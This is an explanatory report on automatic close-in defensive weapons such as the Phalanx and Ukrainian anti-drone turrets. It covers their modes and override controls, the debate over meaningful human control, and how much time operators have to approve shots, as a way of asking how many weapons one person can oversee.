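# How many human operators automatic close-in defensive weapons need

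## How automatic close-in weapons work and what people do in them

A close-in weapon is a short-range gun or launcher that defends one ship, vehicle or site against a missile, shell, drone or aircraft about to strike it. It fires at whatever has got past the longer-range weapons. Most large warships carry at least one. Targets at this distance arrive fast, so engineers automated nearly the whole job from the start. On the first American model, which entered service in 1980, a radar could find an incoming missile, a computer could aim the gun, and the gun could open fire without anyone touching a control. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), an article for the U.S. Navy's weapons centre at Dahlgren, says the purpose is to respond automatically, faster than a human can react.

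Crews still stand watch over automatic close-in weapons. Whether each gun needs its own operator or one person can look after several depends on which tasks the weapon does by itself and which it leaves to the crew. This section examines the American Phalanx. It is the most numerous weapon of its type, with about 900 built for 22 navies by February 2007, according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval guns. The US Navy has also released a good deal about how its crews operate it.

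### One engagement by a Phalanx gun

The Phalanx has its gun and radars on a single mount, while other naval guns rely on equipment spread around the ship. (A mount is one gun or launcher with its drive.) The gun is a six-barrelled 20-millimetre rotary cannon of a type also used on aircraft. A white dome above it holds one radar antenna for searching and another for tracking. The mount needs little from the ship beyond electricity and cooling water, so it can keep working if the ship's other sensors are damaged.

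An engagement is one decision to fire at one target and the shots that follow. It begins with the search antenna, which measures the bearing, range, speed, heading and altitude of everything it detects. The original version's antenna could not search high enough to detect steeply diving missiles, and a 1988 upgrade replaced it with one that covers the sky from the horizon to straight overhead.

The computer then tests whether each contact is a threat. It discards anything moving away from the ship. If a contact is approaching but not heading straight for the ship, the computer works out from its course and speed whether it could still turn and hit. Finally, it compares the contact's speed with a lower and an upper limit, which the operator can adjust within the bounds of the system. The Phalanx does not use identification friend or foe, the coded radio reply by which aircraft identify themselves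 to their own side, so a friendly aircraft flying low and fast towards the ship can meet every criterion for a threat.

In automatic operation, the 1988 version ranks the first six threats at about 9,100 metres and engages at about 3,600 metres, according to NavWeaps. The mount turns towards the chosen target at up to 115 degrees a second. The tracking antenna then takes over from the search antenna, covering a much smaller patch of sky but locating the target far more precisely. The computer tracks the target until the calculated chance of a hit is highest. The weapon then either fires or shows the operator a recommendation to fire, depending on the mode.

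Published figures for the range at which this happens differ. NavWeaps lists a maximum effective range of 1,490 metres. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) gives the gun's range as 300 metres to 5 kilometres, with low effectiveness inside 500 metres and beyond a few kilometres. The official figure is secret, so all of these are rough.

The Phalanx gun fires 3,000 rounds a minute, or 4,500 in later versions, either continuously or in bursts of 60 or 100. Unlike older guns, it corrects its aim by tracking its own shells. Its radar follows both the target and the outgoing shells, and its computer adjusts the aim to bring the shells onto the target. An ordinary fire-control computer aims by predicting where the shells will go, and the system doesn't measure the miss if wind or a slight misalignment throws them off. *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons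 System (CIWS)*, a fact sheet from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), attributes the gun's ability to hit fast-moving missiles to this closed loop of tracking and correction. The designers also made the gun scatter its shells slightly to cover any remaining aiming error.

After firing, the computer checks whether it has destroyed the target, ceases fire and turns to the next one. The 1988 version matches the length of the burst to the type of target, which saves ammunition for further engagements. This is necessary because a full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts only about 21 seconds at the higher rate of fire.

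### Panels, modes and the hold-fire command

Nobody sits on the mount. The naval training text *Close-In Weapons Subsystem* divides the equipment into the gun with its radars, a remote control panel and a local control panel. The remote panel is in the combat information centre, the room where the crew collects radar and radio reports and directs the ship's weapons. The local panel is part of the mount's control station, where technicians also run tests and retrieve recorded data from past engagements.

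The crew can set a Phalanx to automatic or manual mode from either panel. In automatic mode, the mount carries out the whole sequence on its own, from search to kill check. In manual mode, the mount still finds, tests and tracks the target and shows the recommendation, and the operator then fires but does not aim the gun by hand. The mount also has a stand-by state, in which it waits for someone to switch it to one of these two modes.

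A hold-fire command stops a mount from firing while it goes on tracking. On the Phalanx, the operator does this with a manual override, which can break off an engagement that the computer has begun. At 4,500 rounds a minute, a burst of 100 lasts 1.3 seconds, about as long as a shell takes to cover the gun's effective range. An operator who reacts to the first shots can therefore stop at most part of the burst, and cannot stop shells already in the air. The override is most useful before the gun opens fire or between bursts.

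The current model, Block 1B, has a heat-sensing camera, which the U.S. Navy fact file links to a wider set of targets. These are small fast boats, helicopters and drones, as well as the missiles and fast aircraft that the gun engages automatically. The camera came with control stations, where operators can see and identify a target before firing, according to RTX, the manufacturer, in *Last line of defense*. Identification matters because a boat near a harbour may be a fishing boat, and checking whether it exceeds a set speed and is approaching is a poor way to tell.

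The other change is in who controls the gun. The early Phalanx worked entirely apart from the rest of the ship. The Navy has since connected it to the combat systems of many ships. In one later version, according to the FAS fact sheet, the ship's command system controls the mount's sensors, mode and doctrine (the stored rules for when to engage). On such a ship, the sailor at the Phalanx panel may not be the person who decides how much the gun can do on its own.

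### Approval, veto and preset

Writers usually classify automatic weapons by whether a person is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, but names that describe what the person can do are plainer.

In approval mode, the weapon tracks and aims but fires only when a person approves. This is called having a human in the loop, and the Phalanx works this way in manual mode.

In veto mode, also called "human on the loop", the weapon fires by itself unless a person stops it in time. A Phalanx in automatic mode works this way when a sailor is at the panel, knows what the gun is tracking and can reach the override.

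In preset mode, the weapon fires by itself within limits someone set beforehand, and no one is able or expected to step in. People call this having the human "out of the loop." A Phalanx in automatic mode also works this way if no one is at the panel or if the missile arrives too quickly for the sailor there to judge it.

The panel therefore has one setting, automatic, for two different arrangements. The weapon can move from veto to preset without anyone touching a switch or giving an order, because a sailor looks away or because the target is faster than the last one. A manufacturer who describes such a gun as having a human on the loop is making a promise that depends partly on the crew and the attack, which the manufacturer doesn't control.

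Commanders deliberately choose between manual and automatic, and they have chosen differently with the same weapon. The best-documented case is the American frigate *Stark*, which two Iraqi missiles struck in the Persian Gulf on 17 May 1987. Her captain, Glenn Brindel, told reporters that he normally kept the Phalanx in manual because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that posed no threat (*No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*, Los Angeles Times). He understood the weapon's threat test reasonably well. In the Gulf War of 1991, another frigate, the *Jarrett*, ran her Phalanx in automatic.

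On the night of the attack, the *Stark*'s gun was in neither working mode. Brindel said afterwards that it had been in manual, but the 1987 inquiry report, in the copy that the U.S. Navy (2018) released, found that it had stayed in stand-by throughout. The difference matters because in manual the gun still searches for targets and warns the crew. Within days of the attack, unnamed officials told reporters that the Phalanx should have given an alert even in manual, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning*.

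Designers still determine which modes exist, what the operator can see, and whether the override works fast enough to be useful. Within those limits, the commander decides how much the gun may do alone, and can change that decision from one hour to the next.

### The jobs behind the word "operator"

Several people on a warship share the work of running a Phalanx, and they do some of it days before any attack.

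Someone has to decide whether to turn the weapon on and which mode to use. In the U.S. Navy, the captain delegates that authority to the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's defence from the combat information centre. *Division Officer Training*, a Navy course sheet republished by the Federation of American Scientists, describes this officer as the captain's representative, appointed in writing and usually authorised to release weapons. A weapons coordinator passes firing orders to the gun and missile teams. On the *Stark*, the second-in-command could also direct the tactical action officer or take over from him in an emergency. None of these people needs to be near the Phalanx panel.

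People also enter the speeds that the threat test allows and set the firing zone, meaning the directions, elevations, ranges and times in which the mount may fire. According to the same course sheet, the watch officer in the combat information centre is responsible for making sure that sensors and weapons are set for the threat the ship expects. Choosing these settings is a human decision about whom to shoot at, and in automatic mode it may be the last such decision anyone makes.

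The sailor at the panel approves or stops shots, acting on orders or on authority given in advance. In approval mode, the sailor fires when the recommendation appears. In veto mode, the sailor usually has nothing to do for weeks but may then have to intervene within a second or two.

The watch must also notice when the weapon is not working. The *Stark* inquiry found that the ship's Phalanx had been failing one of its routine tests on and off, because of what later turned out to be a wrongly connected wire in the circuit that measures the gun's elevation. The captain knew about the failures but filed no fault report, because his combat systems officer had told him that the gun would still work and that a replacement for the suspect part was on order. The crew had last fired the gun, for calibration or training, on 22 March, eight weeks before the attack, and the calibration was overdue. Such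 trouble was common with the Phalanx. NavWeaps cites Navy records for the late 1990s in which it was available only 72 to 81 per cent of the time, so a supervisor with four mounts on the screen may have only three that work.

People also load and repair the weapons. Changing the early magazine took two people 10 to 30 minutes, and pre-loaded cassettes later cut that to under five minutes. A technician needs six to eight months of training. A ship needs this work, but it does not require anyone to watch the sky, and it does not grow with the number of targets the way a supervisor's work does.

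The operator ratio, the number of mounts for which one person on watch is responsible, therefore excludes loaders and repair crews. Even good sources cause confusion by counting them together with operators. NavWeaps gives the standard crew of an early Phalanx as three enlisted men and adds that later versions may need only one at a monitoring station, with at least two more to change the ammunition. A reader could conclude from this that the gun needs three people or one, but the operator ratio counts only the one on watch.

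Even that figure needs care, because the tactical action officer is responsible for every weapon aboard, including the Phalanx. A ratio therefore means little unless it specifies which position it counts. For comparing weapons, the useful position is the person who can approve or stop the shot, though this person may have other duties. A dedicated operator is a person on watch who has one mount and no other duty. The *Stark* had one Phalanx and one sailor assigned to it, a one-to-one ratio on paper, but he was not a dedicated operator because he also ran a fire-control radar console. One officer likewise held two of the watch positions above him.

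Many ships carry more than one mount. NavWeaps lists one Phalanx for a frigate, two for a cruiser or destroyer, and three or four for an aircraft carrier. So the question of how many mounts one person can oversee already comes up on ordinary warships.

### Other families of weapon

The Dutch Goalkeeper, a ship gun from the same years as the Phalanx, does much the same job with a heavier 30-millimetre cannon. Once a crew has activated it, it handles everything from search to destruction and picks the next target by itself. It differs from the Phalanx in two ways that matter for supervision. Its search radar, which can handle up to 18 targets at once, uses identification friend or foe to rule out friendly aircraft, and a camera shows the operator what the gun is aiming at. An upgrade that the Dutch navy first installed in 2016 lets several Goalkeepers work together.

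Some close-in weapons fire missiles. SeaRAM, which Kunstmann counts as an offshoot of the Phalanx, combines that gun's radar and camera with a launcher for small guided missiles, which give it a longer range. For the supervisor, it is still a single mount.

On land, the U.S. Army adapted the Phalanx to shoot down rockets and mortar shells after its chief of staff asked in 2004 for better protection for bases in Iraq. The first two systems arrived there in May 2005. The gun sits on a trailer, and separate ground radars supplement its own by detecting incoming rounds and working out where they came from. When they detect one, the system sets off warning lights so that people can take cover, and clears the gun to fire. The gun's shells explode by themselves if they miss, so that they don't come down intact on people below. Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* notes that the Phalanx can fire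 autonomously or under manual command, so the land gun raises the same question about modes, but with friendly aircraft and a town nearby.

Vehicle protection systems, the smallest and quickest of these weapons, guard a single tank or troop carrier against rocket-propelled grenades and anti-tank missiles. Soviet naval infantry had one, called Drozd, on its tanks in the early 1980s. Israel's Trophy and Iron Fist and Russia's Arena came later. Sensors on the vehicle detect the incoming round, and a launcher fires a charge or a small projectile to break it up close to the hull. The crew has no time to approve an interception when a grenade is fired from across a street, so their main decision is when to have the system on.

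Camera-guided machine-gun turrets are the newest family, and Ukrainian forces used them against drones in 2025 and 2026. Software finds the drone in a camera picture, follows it and aims the gun. A person in a shelter some distance away may still decide whether to fire. The targets are generally much slower than anti-ship missiles, which makes approval mode more practical. But a machine gun covers only a small patch of sky, so defending a city or a power station takes many turrets, and giving each one its own operator soon becomes expensive.

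## Three views on whether a person must approve each shot

A city with twenty anti-drone turrets needs twenty people on watch if every turret has its own operator, a handful if each operator handles several turrets, and nobody at the triggers if the turrets fire by themselves. The choice depends on what role a person should have at the moment of firing. Some writers want a person to approve every engagement. Others would let one supervisor watch the weapons and stop them when something goes wrong. A third group thinks people exercise most of their control earlier, when they design, test, place and switch on the weapon.

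Most of the arguments come from a wider debate about autonomous weapons, which pick and attack targets without further human input. Automatic defensive guns fit awkwardly into that debate because they have been able to do this for more than forty years and few people want to ban them. None of the main authors says how many guns one person can oversee, but each author's view of what the person is there to do implies a staffing level.

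### What "meaningful human control" asks for

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* credits the group with putting human control at the centre of the debate, through a series of papers arguing that international law should require it over individual attacks. Article 36 deliberately left the wording loose so that governments could negotiate its meaning. The phrase also let diplomats, who had been stuck on how to define autonomy, discuss the role of people instead.

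Whether a person must approve each shot from a close-in weapon depends largely on what counts as an individual attack. It could be a single engagement, a raid by a dozen missiles, or a whole night with the gun in automatic mode. Someone who counts each engagement separately will want a person to approve every one, while someone who counts the whole night as one attack may be satisfied if the captain chose the mode and the firing zone that evening.

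People also disagree about where the control should come from. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, divide the proposals into three elements. The technological element is what engineers build into the weapon, such as limits on the types of target it can attack. The conditional element covers where, when and for how long people may use it. The decision-making element covers what the person at the controls must understand and be able to do. On a Phalanx, the threat test belongs to the technological element, the firing zone to the conditional one, and the sailor at the panel to the decision-making one.

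Bode and Watts drew these elements from two documents, one by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the Red Cross, and the other by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Both documents call for all three elements, but neither ranks them. Ranking them matters for staffing, because a navy that can make up for a weak decision-making element with a good firing zone needs far fewer people at the panels.

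### Approval for every engagement

*Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, is the best-known case against letting weapons choose their own targets. It calls for a treaty banning weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. The ban would also cover weapons whose human supervisor has so little oversight that they effectively act on their own, even if the supervisor has a stop button.

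One premise is that only a person can judge context. The laws of war require attackers to tell civilians from fighters and to weigh the harm to civilians against the military gain. Human Rights Watch gives the example of a frightened civilian and a threatening enemy, whom a soldier can tell apart only by understanding what each intends. Close-in weapons can raise a similar problem when they fire at aircraft and boats with people in them, though not when they fire at missiles. A friendly aircraft can meet the Phalanx's criteria for a threat, but a person may know that the ship is expecting a damaged aircraft to return.

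Human Rights Watch also argues that someone must answer for the shot. If a weapon picks its own target and kills the wrong people, a court could try to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer liable, but this would be difficult and arguably unfair. The court can't punish the machine. With approval mode, investigators at least know who made the decision and can ask why.

The remaining premise is that a chance to stop the weapon comes too late to be useful. Human Rights Watch cites P. W. Singer, a writer on military robotics, who says that the operator of the land-based Phalanx has only half a second to override it. Singer adds that few operators would challenge a machine they believe has better judgement. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. An operator who has seen the gun work correctly a hundred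 times has good reason to trust it, and half a second is too short to find signs of a mistake.

Bode and Watts apply this reasoning to defensive weapons. They catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems, from ship guns to missile batteries, and studied five cases in which such systems shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. They conclude that automation has left operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles." An operator has little to do for most of a watch, but when a target appears, they have seconds to work out how the machine classified it, what else is in the sky and whether the machine is wrong.

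Bode and Watts argue that an approval button doesn't solve this problem because approval can turn into a veto with a time limit when the system works at machine speed. They prefer to reserve "in the loop" for people who deliberate about a target themselves or choose one from a list. They also quote Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, who wrote for Article 36 that a person pressing a fire button "without cognitive clarity or awareness" is not exercising control in any substantive sense. Bode and Watts want international law to require that operators understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the system's choice and call off an attack.

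An operator who must understand the situation around one gun, and have time to doubt the target it has selected, cannot also do this for a second gun with another target in another direction. Two mounts could share an operator if their targets always came one at a time, but an enemy who knows this will send several at once. A force that accepts the argument therefore needs a dedicated operator for each mount, or close to it.

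Even supporters of a ban hesitate to go this far with close-in weapons. Human Rights Watch wrote that automatic defences seem less dangerous to civilians because they stay in one place and shoot at munitions. It asked only for further study, but warned that fragments from a successful interception can injure people below. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots went further in 2020, writing that the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome rocket defence seem to be under meaningful human control because they operate within tight limits, their targets are munitions and a person can override them.

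Bode and Watts reject this exemption. They argue that decades of using such weapons have led armed forces to regard a very small human role as normal, and that this habit will weaken any rule diplomats write for newer weapons. This argument would hold even if no Phalanx ever fired at the wrong target. Their evidence is harder to apply to the guns themselves, since all five shoot-downs involved missile systems. They also left vehicle protection systems out of their catalogue.

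The British government has claimed that it already meets the approval standard. In 2014, Lord Astor of Hever said in a parliamentary answer for the defence ministry that a human authorises every release of weapons in British operations. He said that the Phalanx, for example, may find the target itself but still needs a person to authorise firing. But British doctrine published in 2017 describes the Phalanx as able to destroy incoming rockets in automatic mode. The two statements are compatible if "authorise" can mean switching the gun to automatic, but then one authorisation may cover any number of shots.

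### One supervisor with a veto

Paul Scharre, in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), puts law and ethics aside and asks what makes a weapon safe to use. Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, distinguishes three jobs a person may do: an "essential operator" does something the weapon needs in order to work, a "moral agent" judges whether the attack is right, and a "fail-safe" steps in when the weapon malfunctions or circumstances change.

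Scharre illustrates the three roles with an air attack on a Serbian radar in 1999. An American weapons officer was steering a bomb by the picture from its nose camera. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the bomb into an empty field. He was guiding the weapon, judging the target and preventing a mistake at the same time.

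On a close-in weapon, the machine does the guiding. The moral judgement is also much simpler when the target is an anti-ship missile, because nobody is aboard the missile and it will hit the ship unless something stops it. The person's main remaining job is to act as a fail-safe, which doesn't require approving each shot. Scharre accepts that a supervisor may notice a fault only after the weapon has fired wrongly. The supervisor's purpose is to stop the weapon before it fires many more wrong shots.

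Scharre compares weapons by their "damage potential", the harm a faulty weapon could do before someone corrects it. This depends on how dangerous the weapon's task is, how quickly it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it reaches and how long a person needs to intervene. A Phalanx does fairly well by this measure because its range is short and its magazine lasts only seconds. A faulty Phalanx can still kill people in that time, but it cannot move across a region attacking one target after another.

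Scharre prefers human approval when there is time for it. He takes the U.S. Army's land-based Phalanx as a model. Its computer automatically blocks fire around friendly aircraft, which it can track more reliably than a person can. An operator then confirms that the target is a rocket or mortar shell and that the area is clear. Scharre compares the operator to a circuit breaker on a stock exchange, which halts trading when prices fall too fast. The gun needs a new approval before each engagement, so one mistake does not lead straight to another.

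Veto mode is for attacks too fast or too numerous for a person to approve each shot. Rockets and missiles arriving together could overwhelm human operators, and Scharre counts at least 30 countries that have bought defences with such a mode for this reason. He considers it acceptable as they use it now. The weapons defend ships, bases and vehicles with people on them, and they attack objects. Their supervisors can also reach and physically disable them without relying on a radio link. In the U.S. Army's published interview *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, he says that larger air defence systems have had accidents but that their crews could immediately take back control. He contrasts these systems with robots that hunt for targets far from any supervisor.

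Scharre does not say how many mounts one supervisor may have. On his reasoning, one supervisor could have several if a single hold-fire command reaches every mount and the supervisor can quickly see that something is wrong. But each additional mount of the same type adds to the possible harm, because identical mounts are likely to share software faults. If one of four mounts misidentifies a friendly helicopter, the other three may do so at the same moment.

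Ships provide a precedent, since one tactical action officer already answers for every close-in mount aboard. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a leading advocate of a treaty, and Scharre, a defence analyst who opposes no particular weapon, reach much the same conclusion about this type of weapon. The Campaign's reasons for exempting the Phalanx largely match Scharre's conditions.

### Control before the attack

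People who think nobody is needed at the moment of firing point out that many decisions come before it. Bode and Watts cite Merel Ekelhof, who studies how armed forces choose targets, for the point that a machine's use of force comes at the end of a long chain of connected steps. On a ship, the sailor by the panel is only one of many people who help decide what the gun will shoot. The others include the engineers who wrote the threat test, the officer who entered its speed limits and the captain who chose the mode.

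*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) develops this idea most fully. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, starts from the difference between quick reactions and slow, reflective reasoning. Training can speed up reactions, up to a point, but nobody can deliberate faster on demand. If the law requires a person to think carefully before using force, and an attack leaves only a few seconds to respond, the careful thinking has to happen before the attack.

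Devitt proposes an "advance control directive," in which people with the authority to order an attack decide beforehand what an autonomous system may do and under what circumstances. She models it on the advance care directive, in which a patient sets out which treatments to give or withhold in case the patient later cannot decide. The people writing the control directive would first work with the system in development, exercises and trials. Simulations would slow down the system's fastest decisions so that people could examine each one, and speed up long quiet periods so that they could stay alert to what it does. If the system later did something unreasonable, investigators could compare its actions with the directive.

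According to Devitt, people struggle to take responsibility as events unfold if many systems act at once, or if systems act very fast or very slowly. All three apply to a group of close-in weapons, because several mounts may fire at the same time and within seconds, after weeks of inactivity. Devitt also holds that people are morally responsible only if they know what they are doing, are able to decide and can reasonably foresee the result. A rested commander who has tested the gun and chosen its settings meets these conditions better than a tired sailor who has two seconds to look at a screen.

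In international talks, an American delegation similarly argued that an operator "reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes recommended by the weapon system" exercises little if any judgement, and that automation can itself put human judgement into effect (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, 2020). American policy uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" partly because officials thought "control" might imply constant human input. Firlej and Taeihagh use "direct control" for a person's power to override a machine and "indirect control" for justified trust, produced by testing and design, in how the machine will perform. American policy keeps some direct control as well, since a weapon that can't carry out an engagement as its operators intended should break it off or ask for human input.

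The makers of automatic turrets have made the boldest claims. According to Kyiv Post, the developers of Sky Sentinel, a Ukrainian machine-gun turret, said that "there's no need for a soldier to manually operate the turret." Once the crew has positioned it and connected it to radar data, the turret finds, tracks and shoots at drones by itself. The developers estimate that one city would need 10 to 30 turrets at about $150,000 each. Giving each turret its own operator around the clock, in eight-hour watches, would take 30 to 90 people a day. However, the claims about what the turret can do come from its makers, and a turret that needs no manual operator may still have someone watching it with a stop switch.

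In preset mode, the number of mounts a force can run depends on how many its staff can test, site and keep correctly set, rather than on how many a person can watch. That work also takes people, but they can do most of it before an attack and in daylight.

### What each side says against the others

The usual objection to approving every shot is that it loses ships, because an enemy can send more missiles than a crew can approve in time. Scharre makes this point about saturation attacks, which involve more targets at once than the defence can handle one after another. The American delegation's point about reflexive button-pressing adds a different objection, that approval under such pressure wouldn't involve much judgement anyway.

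Bode and Watts agree that rushed approval is worth little, but they conclude that governments should not develop a weapon if people cannot exercise real judgement over it. This argument is stronger for weapons that a country chooses to send against others than for a gun that defends a ship, because the attacker decides how fast the missile flies and the defender cannot gain time by giving up the gun. A government could still require approval for shots at slower targets, such as boats and most drones, where the time pressure comes partly from how it chose to run the defence.

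Critics of relying on a single supervisor argue that the job combines responsibility with very little power. Human Rights Watch doubts that people can or will override the machine in time. Devitt's concern about boredom also applies, because the supervisor has to stay alert through long quiet periods and then follow several mounts at once. Bode and Watts add that the operator at the bottom of the chain often takes the blame for others' failures in designing and running the system. Scharre answers that a supervisor can prevent repeated mistakes even when the first happens too quickly to stop. This is a good answer when a faulty gun keeps firing at friendly aircraft, but a weak one when a single airliner crosses the gun's path once.

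Scharre compares supervising weapons during a saturation attack to playing fast chess with a computer's help. Teams of a person and a computer have beaten computers playing alone, but in games with only 30 to 60 seconds for each move, the person adds nothing and may introduce errors. If he is right, the supervisor can contribute almost nothing to individual shots in a heavy raid and is there only to shut down a gun that has plainly gone wrong.

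Control in advance depends on people foreseeing what the weapon will meet, and Scharre doubts they can do this reliably for complicated systems. He recalls that eight American F-22 fighters suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment. Everyone knew about the line, but nobody had tested how the software would behave when crossing it. Even if a weapon wrongly attacked a friendly aircraft only once in every 10,000 encounters, a large campaign with a million encounters would produce about 100 wrong attacks. An enemy who learns the preset rules can also try to trick the weapon into breaking them or firing at its own side.

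Sharing control among many people also makes it harder to assign blame. If an engineer, a test team, a planning officer and a captain all shaped the decision, each can blame the others after a wrong shot. Devitt's written directive is meant to prevent this by recording who authorised what. However, she leaves its legal requirements to later work and leaves open whether autonomous systems behave predictably enough for the method to work. Outside checks might help. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper that lists the Phalanx among weapons able to attack without a trigger pull for each shot, calls for certification before the military awards a contract. Certification would give officials evidence of where a system works and where it is likely to fail.

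The doubts about foresight apply more to some close-in weapons than to others. Scharre accepts that the risks may be manageable for extremely simple autonomous weapons in limited, controlled settings. The original Phalanx comes fairly close to that description, because its threat test uses a few rules about course and speed that an officer can learn. A turret that recognises drones in a camera picture may be much harder to predict. Scharre cites a study in which image-recognition networks identified patterns resembling static as animals or objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. Settings chosen in advance may therefore be least reliable for the newest turrets, whose makers are the most eager to do without an operator.

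### The questions on which they part

Much of the disagreement depends on how much time the operator has. If a person can understand a target and approve the shot before the gun has to fire, requiring approval has little downside, and Scharre would choose it too. If there isn't enough time, requiring approval means accepting some hits. One navy could therefore reasonably require approval for shots at slow drones but give the operator only a veto against supersonic missiles. The operator needs enough time to see that something is wrong, which takes longer than pressing a button.

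The two kinds of error also endanger different people. If a gun fails to fire when it should, the ship's own crew may die, while a gun that fires wrongly may kill friendly pilots, fishermen or airline passengers. Human Rights Watch writes mainly with civilians in mind, but a captain has to think first about the missile coming towards the ship. Evidence about how often each error happens and how many people it kills cannot settle how much extra danger a crew should accept to protect strangers. The answer may differ between a peacetime patrol and a war in which missiles arrive every week.

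How often supervisors catch the machine's errors is also uncertain. Singer expects them to challenge it very rarely, whereas Scharre expects them at least to stop it from repeating a mistake. If Singer is right, Bode and Watts would see a reason to restrict the weapons, while Devitt would see a reason to move the decision to an earlier, calmer moment. If supervisors catch a useful share of errors, the case for keeping one on watch becomes much stronger.

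The number of mounts one person can oversee depends partly on attention. It is easy to watch four idle guns, and perhaps to order all four to hold fire, but it is harder to notice that one is tracking the wrong aircraft while the other three fire correctly. A ratio that works on a quiet night may therefore fail during a raid. The number also depends on the supervisor's job, since approving every target takes more attention than watching for a gun that has obviously malfunctioned.

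Finally, they differ over whether a firing zone can replace human judgement. Whoever sets a zone assumes in advance that anything approaching fast inside it is probably hostile. That assumption may be safe for hours far out at sea in wartime, but near an airport or a fishing harbour it can become false within a minute if a friendly helicopter changes course. Devitt trusts careful people to anticipate such changes and write them into the directive, while Bode and Watts want someone to look at the particular target. The right choice depends on how quickly traffic in the zone changes and whether anyone updates the settings when it does.

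## How much time there is for a human decision

An operator can approve a shot only between learning about a target and the last useful moment to fire. That interval depends on a few distances and speeds, and at least rough figures are published for most of them.

Time to decide = (range at which the weapon has a firm track − range at which its shells must start hitting) ÷ closing speed − time to aim − flight time of the shells

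A firm track is a set of measurements steady enough to aim by. Closing speed is how fast the target is approaching. If a source gives the range at which the gun must start firing, rather than the range at which shells must start hitting, the calculation leaves out the shells' flight time, because they fly after the decision.

### Missiles against a Phalanx

According to NavWeaps, the 1988 Phalanx ranks threats at about 9,100 metres and engages them at about 3,600. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers the 5,500 metres between those points in about 18 seconds. One flying at 850 metres a second takes 6.5 seconds. Defense Industry Daily puts the speed of supersonic anti-ship missiles at roughly 800 to 1,600 metres a second. At 1,600 metres a second, a missile covers the same distance in 3.4 seconds.

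Turning the mount, spinning up the barrels and getting a shell to the target take about three seconds in total. The current mount needs about one second for a quarter turn and nearly two for a half turn, calculated from its top speed and acceleration. The barrels of early guns took up to half a second to spin up. A shell leaves the muzzle at 1,113 metres a second and slows down in flight, so it takes somewhat more than 1.3 seconds to reach the gun's listed effective range of 1,490 metres. Subtracting the three seconds leaves about 15 seconds against the subsonic missile, 3.5 against the one at 850 metres a second and half a second against the fastest.

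These rough figures may be too low because the mount can turn while the operator thinks, and because "engage" may mean the moment the gun opens fire, in which case the flight time doesn't count. They may also be too high, because the ranking at 9,100 metres relies on the search antenna, and the more precise tracking antenna takes over only afterwards.

A crew can also gain time to decide by firing later, but this leaves less time to shoot. Waiting until the subsonic missile is 1,490 metres away adds seven seconds but leaves only five before it hits the ship. Against the missile travelling at 850 metres a second, waiting until the same distance adds 2.5 seconds and leaves less than two. There may not be time for a second burst if the gun needs one.

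### Drones against a turret

Machine-gun turrets have a much shorter range, but many of their targets are slow. A BBC News Ukraine report republished by Inshe.tv describes the Sky Sentinel turrets that defend Kyiv. A representative of Carmine Sky, the company that runs them, says their effective range is 2 kilometres, which fog can cut to 500 metres. In CNA's *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones*, the Ukrainian air force's spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, puts the range at "about one kilometre plus", and only when the conditions and the drone's angle of approach are favourable.

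The speeds are also uncertain. The Irish Times' *Russia's new jet-powered drones are fuelling anxiety in Ukraine* (2026) quotes Ukrainian officials as saying that the jet drones reach about 595 kilometres an hour (165 metres a second), roughly three times the speed of the propeller models (55 metres a second). Meduza's *Kyiv starts installing turrets to defend against jet-powered drones* (2026) says the jets are three to four times faster, while UA.News' *Jet-powered drones traveling at 400 km/h* (2026) gives a lower speed in its title, equivalent to 111 metres a second.

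A turret with a reach of 2 kilometres has a propeller drone in range for 40 seconds if the drone flies at 50 metres a second, or 36 seconds at 55. A jet drone flying three to four times as fast as the slower of these speeds, at 150 to 200 metres a second, is in range for 10 to 13 seconds, or 18 if the speed from UA.News is right. These times assume that the drone flies straight at the turret. A drone that crosses to the side spends less time in range.

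| Target and weapon | Distance | Speed | Time | What must happen in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsonic missile, Phalanx | 5,500 m | 300 m/s | 18 s | Deciding and aiming |
| Supersonic missile, Phalanx | 5,500 m | 850 m/s | 6.5 s | Deciding and aiming |
| Propeller drone, turret in clear weather | 2,000 m | 55 m/s | 36 s | Deciding, aiming and shooting |
| Jet drone, turret in clear weather | 2,000 m | 165 m/s | 12 s | Deciding, aiming and shooting |
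| Jet drone, turret at the air force's range | 1,000 m | 165 m/s | 6 s | Deciding, aiming and shooting |
| Propeller drone, turret in fog | 500 m | 55 m/s | 9 s | Deciding, aiming and shooting |
| Jet drone, turret in fog | 500 m | 165 m/s | 3 s | Deciding, aiming and shooting |

Gunners have more time than this against some drones. Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, a Ukrainian air force reserve officer, says in The New Voice of Ukraine's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) that attacking drones come down low near the target, and that one slowed down as it tried to hit a bridge in Kyiv. A turret beside the bridge would have had more time than if the drone had flown at top speed.

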